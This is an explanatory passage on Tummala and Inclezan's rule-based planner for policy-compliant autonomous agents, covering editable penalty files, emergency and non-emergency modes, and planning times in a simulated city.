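A planner can avoid retraining by computing a new plan from the rules each time. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, store rules and penalties in a text file, which a program translates for a logical solver. In their simulated city of 14 locations, speeding incurs 1 point for less than 10 miles per hour over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19, and 3 points for 20 or more. To change one of these numbers, or to add a rule about features the planner already represents, a user only needs to edit the file and run the planner again. The solver can also list which rules a plan breaks and the penalty for each.

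The operator chooses between two modes. The emergency mode minimises travel time first and penalties second, while the non-emergency mode does the reverse. On one route, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points. The non-emergency plan stopped for a school bus, took 67 units of time and incurred no penalty points. Tummala and Inclezan add an absolute rule for cases where a violation could harm people, so even an emergency plan stops for pedestrians.

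Neither mode trades penalties off against time. In non-emergency mode, the planner chooses a plan without violations whenever one exists, whether the penalty for speeding is 1 point or 100. Doubling every penalty never changes its choice. For the vehicle to respond to a higher fine as it would to a higher λ, the operator would have to combine time and penalties into a single total.

Planning took less than half a second in a simple building with nine rooms. In the city it took about 4 to 6 seconds with six possible speeds, and 13 to 19 seconds in harder scenarios with eleven speeds. An earlier planner that ignored the size of penalties took less than 2 seconds for the same city routes, but its emergency plans could send the vehicle past crossing pedestrians. Several seconds may be acceptable for choosing a delivery route but not for deciding when to brake, so a vehicle would still need a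 faster controller for braking.
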